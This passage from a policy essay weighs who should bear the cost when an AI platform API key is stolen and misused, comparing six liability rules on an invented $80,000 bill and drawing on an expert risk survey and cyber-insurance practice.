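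A fake plate is much like a stolen key, because in both cases a stranger presents someone else's identifier and the system lets him in. The comparison favours the account holder, since the platform controls access. But hosted AI models change constantly, so key theft falls in the cell where developer and deployer share liability. The word "deployer" is also awkward here, since the thief never touches the account holder's product.

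Kretschmer and colleagues' matrix is weak support for making the account holder and developer share the outsider's loss, because it concerns attackers who use bad data to corrupt what a system learns, and a key thief doesn't change the model. A more useful part of their proposal would give developers of continuously updated systems a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and would bar contracts that pass this duty down to deployers or users. Applied to stolen keys, it would protect the firm much as Colorado's ban on indemnities would.

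They argue for joint liability on practical grounds, because the last company in the chain often has neither the knowledge nor the power to fix the problem. They also warn that a heavy burden on developers favours large companies, which can carry the legal risk more easily.

### What AI experts think about misuse

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The experts scored each type of company or person from 1, not at all responsible, to 5, primarily responsible.

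Developers of general-purpose AI got a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and the experts agreed on this most clearly for malicious use and system safety. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, and companies that supply computing power or data scored comparatively low.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists fraud as one of 24 risks and includes impersonation and humiliating or sexual imagery in that category, so it covers both the hypothetical fraud and the Storm-2139 images. Experts scored only the risks they claimed to know about, which was 93 experts for fraud and 84 for cyberattacks and weapons.

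The survey had no question about stolen credentials, but one expert discussed keys when commenting on cyberattacks. That expert ranked deployers as most responsible because "they operate keys", networks and incident response, and said developers and infrastructure companies should be highly responsible for keeping customers separate and managing keys securely. The expert ranked users near the bottom because they don't control the design or the repair.

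On that reasoning, a small firm's position depends on how it is labelled. MIT defines a deployer as an organisation that builds AI into products or services, for its own staff or for customers, while a user relies on AI without changing it much. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and one that runs its invoices through a ready-made tool is closer to a user, though both could leak the same kind of key. A cloud platform that resells models is also hard to classify, because it both supplies computing power and runs the service.

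The scores are weak evidence about who should pay. The experts were asked who should address a risk, and each score combined duty, ability and contribution to the harm. A developer could score 5 because it is best able to improve safeguards, even if no expert thinks it owes a fraud victim money. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely a matter of values, which more data won't settle. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than most.

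The survey still makes it hard for platforms to claim that informed opinion puts the burden on end users. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the survey, told MIT Sloan that laws may be necessary because those best positioned to reduce AI risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. Saeri and colleagues add that when many parties share responsibility, each can leave the work to the others, so the extra layers should support developers and regulators without replacing them.

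### Six rules for the $80,000 bill

In the invented case, the thief had run up $4,000 in charges when the platform sent its alert, $60,000 when the firm reported the theft and $80,000 when the platform cut off the key. The table shows the outcome under six rules, assuming the platform's computing costs were a quarter of list price, or $20,000. The fixed limit is three months of the firm's normal spending. The waterfall includes a one-hour deadline for acting on a report, which this platform missed.

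| Rule | Firm pays | Platform forgives | Platform's result after computing costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account holder pays all | $80,000 | $0 | Gains $60,000 |
| Fixed limit of $600 on the firm's share | $600 | $79,400 | Loses $19,400 |
| Firm pays until its report | $60,000 | $20,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| Platform pays after its alert | $4,000 | $76,000 | Loses $16,000 |
| Equal split | $40,000 | $40,000 | Gains $20,000 |
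| Waterfall | $0 | $80,000 | Loses $20,000 |

Under three of the rules, the platform profits from the theft if the firm can pay. Even the equal split is profitable for it whenever its costs are below half of list price. The platform then has little financial reason to introduce a cap, apart from wanting to keep its customers. A rule that shares the loss should therefore divide only the platform's costs, excluding its profit margin.

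| Rule | What it encourages | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account holder pays all | Careful customers, if they know the risk and can pay | The platform has no reason to add a cap; one theft can bankrupt a small firm |
| Fixed limit | Caps and fast detection by the platform | Careless customers, first-party fraud, higher prices, refused small customers |
| Firm pays until its report | Watching the account and reporting quickly | Useless against a theft that finishes overnight; the platform may make reporting slow |
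| Platform pays after its alert | Cutting off a suspicious key at once | The platform can avoid liability by not sending alerts; customers ignore the ones they get |
| Equal split | Some care by both | Too little reason for either to act alone; ignores who was at fault |
| Waterfall | Meeting every listed duty | One small failure moves the whole bill; duties go out of date |

A simple fix for the alert rule is to start the clock when spending passes a set multiple of the customer's normal level, whether or not the platform sends an alert.

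Suppose a firm commits first-party fraud by selling its key to a reseller for a tenth of list price and then reporting it stolen. The firm earns $8,000 from the $80,000 of usage. It profits under the fixed limit (where it owes $600), the alert rule ($4,000) and the waterfall (nothing), but loses heavily under the other three rules. The rules that best protect honest customers also need the best checks on whether a theft was real.

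Small customers have the most to gain from a fixed limit, but it may also drive them away. A hobbyist who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. At a 1% risk of a $20,000 theft, the expected loss is $200 at list price, or $50 if computing costs a quarter of that. Either loss might lead a platform to refuse the customer, raise the price or insist on prepayment. The default cap reduces the two figures to $40 and $10, so it also makes a fixed limit affordable.

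A legislature could make the waterfall less harsh by applying it separately to the charges from each period. With a one-hour deadline for the platform and a 12-hour deadline for the firm, the platform would owe $18,000 and the firm $32,000. The other $30,000 built up while neither was late. The platform can spread that loss more easily, which is a reason for it to pay unless the firm's own carelessness let the key out.

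None of these rules should decide who bears the outsider's $400,000 loss, because the alert and the report may have come after the fraudster had what he needed. The example of 10,000 accounts suggests a separate rule for each kind of loss. If the platform bears the loss from stolen usage and careless account holders are liable to outsiders, both have a reason to act, and the total falls to $2.6 million. If the law rarely makes account holders pay outsiders, as now seems likely in much of America, only the cap is worthwhile, and the total is $3.7 million.

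### Proof and deadlines

The rules differ in the proof they require. If the account holder pays everything, nobody has to prove anything about the theft, which is one reason platforms like that rule. A fixed limit or an equal split requires proof that the theft was real. The two timing rules also require a reliable record of when the alert or report arrived. A waterfall requires evidence on every duty, most of it from the platform's own logs.

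Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. In the 10,000-account example, suppose a dispute over fault costs the two sides a combined $3,000. Disputing fault in all 100 capped thefts, where the bills average $4,000, would cost $300,000 a year, as much as the cap. A fixed rule therefore makes sense for small bills, and a fault rule for large ones.

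The platform should have to show that it sent an alert to an address the customer had confirmed, and when. The customer should have to report promptly. Missing records should count against the side that controlled them, because otherwise a platform could win by deleting its logs after a month.

Deadlines need to account for how quickly software can spend money. Every hour the hypothetical platform waits costs $2,000, so a one-hour limit on acting on a report is strict but not excessive. A customer's deadline helps only when the theft is slow. The thieves in the Polish taxi company's case needed 90 minutes, and no sensible rule would require a small firm to respond faster than that at night, so only an automatic limit helps in such cases.

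Claims should also have a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the invoice, so that a customer who checks its bills each month has time to notice misuse. The platform would have to keep its call records for at least that long.

### Insurance

An account holder could insure against both the bill and outsiders' losses. If the insurer can see how carefully a firm looks after its keys, and price the policy accordingly, insurance needn't make the firm careless. With the cap in place, the policy would have an expected cost of $340 a year for a careless account and $170 for a careful one. The $170 difference is more than the $60 that care costs, so the firm would still take care.

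Insurers can check equipment more easily than habits, as Shavell pointed out in 1986. They could confirm that a key works only from certain servers, but not that nobody will paste it into a chat. When they can't tell how careful a customer is, they usually leave part of the loss with the customer. Firms with few assets have less reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium pays for losses they couldn't have paid themselves.

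Cyber policies treat stolen usage unevenly. Many grew out of cover for hacked phone systems and later added crypto-mining attacks. A policy that defines the loss as mining may not cover charges run up by a thief using a chatbot. Some policies are broader. The American insurer Coalition, for example, has sold "service fraud" cover for charges from the fraudulent use of services such as software and cloud infrastructure, which should fit a model sold by API. Such cover often has a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. With a hypothetical $50,000 limit and $5,000 deductible, the firm would recover $50,000 of its $80,000 and bear $30,000.

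The account holder's answers on its insurance application also matter. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had allegedly misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as void. A firm that wrongly says it restricts all its keys could lose its coverage in the same way.

Claims by outsiders are harder to insure. The liability part of a cyber policy usually covers claims over security failures, such as leaked personal data or malware passed on to others. It may not cover a claim by a stranger who lost money to a scam written through the firm's account. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, so it would seldom have paid for the $400,000.

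Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions matter most when a thief's use of the AI leads to an injury, or perhaps to fabricated pictures of a real person. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It covers the use of AI by any person or entity, which, read literally, includes a thief.

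These exclusions apply to claims by others, so they don't necessarily affect cover for the firm's own losses from stolen usage. An account holder should check both kinds of cover separately and ask whether an AI exclusion applies when someone uses the AI without permission.

Shavell argues that if compensation were the only aim, insurance would provide it more cheaply than lawsuits. An outsider that is a business may have crime insurance that covers payments its staff made to a fraudster, often up to a low limit, and it could claim without finding the thief, the key or the account. A private person who loses savings to the same messages rarely has such insurance.
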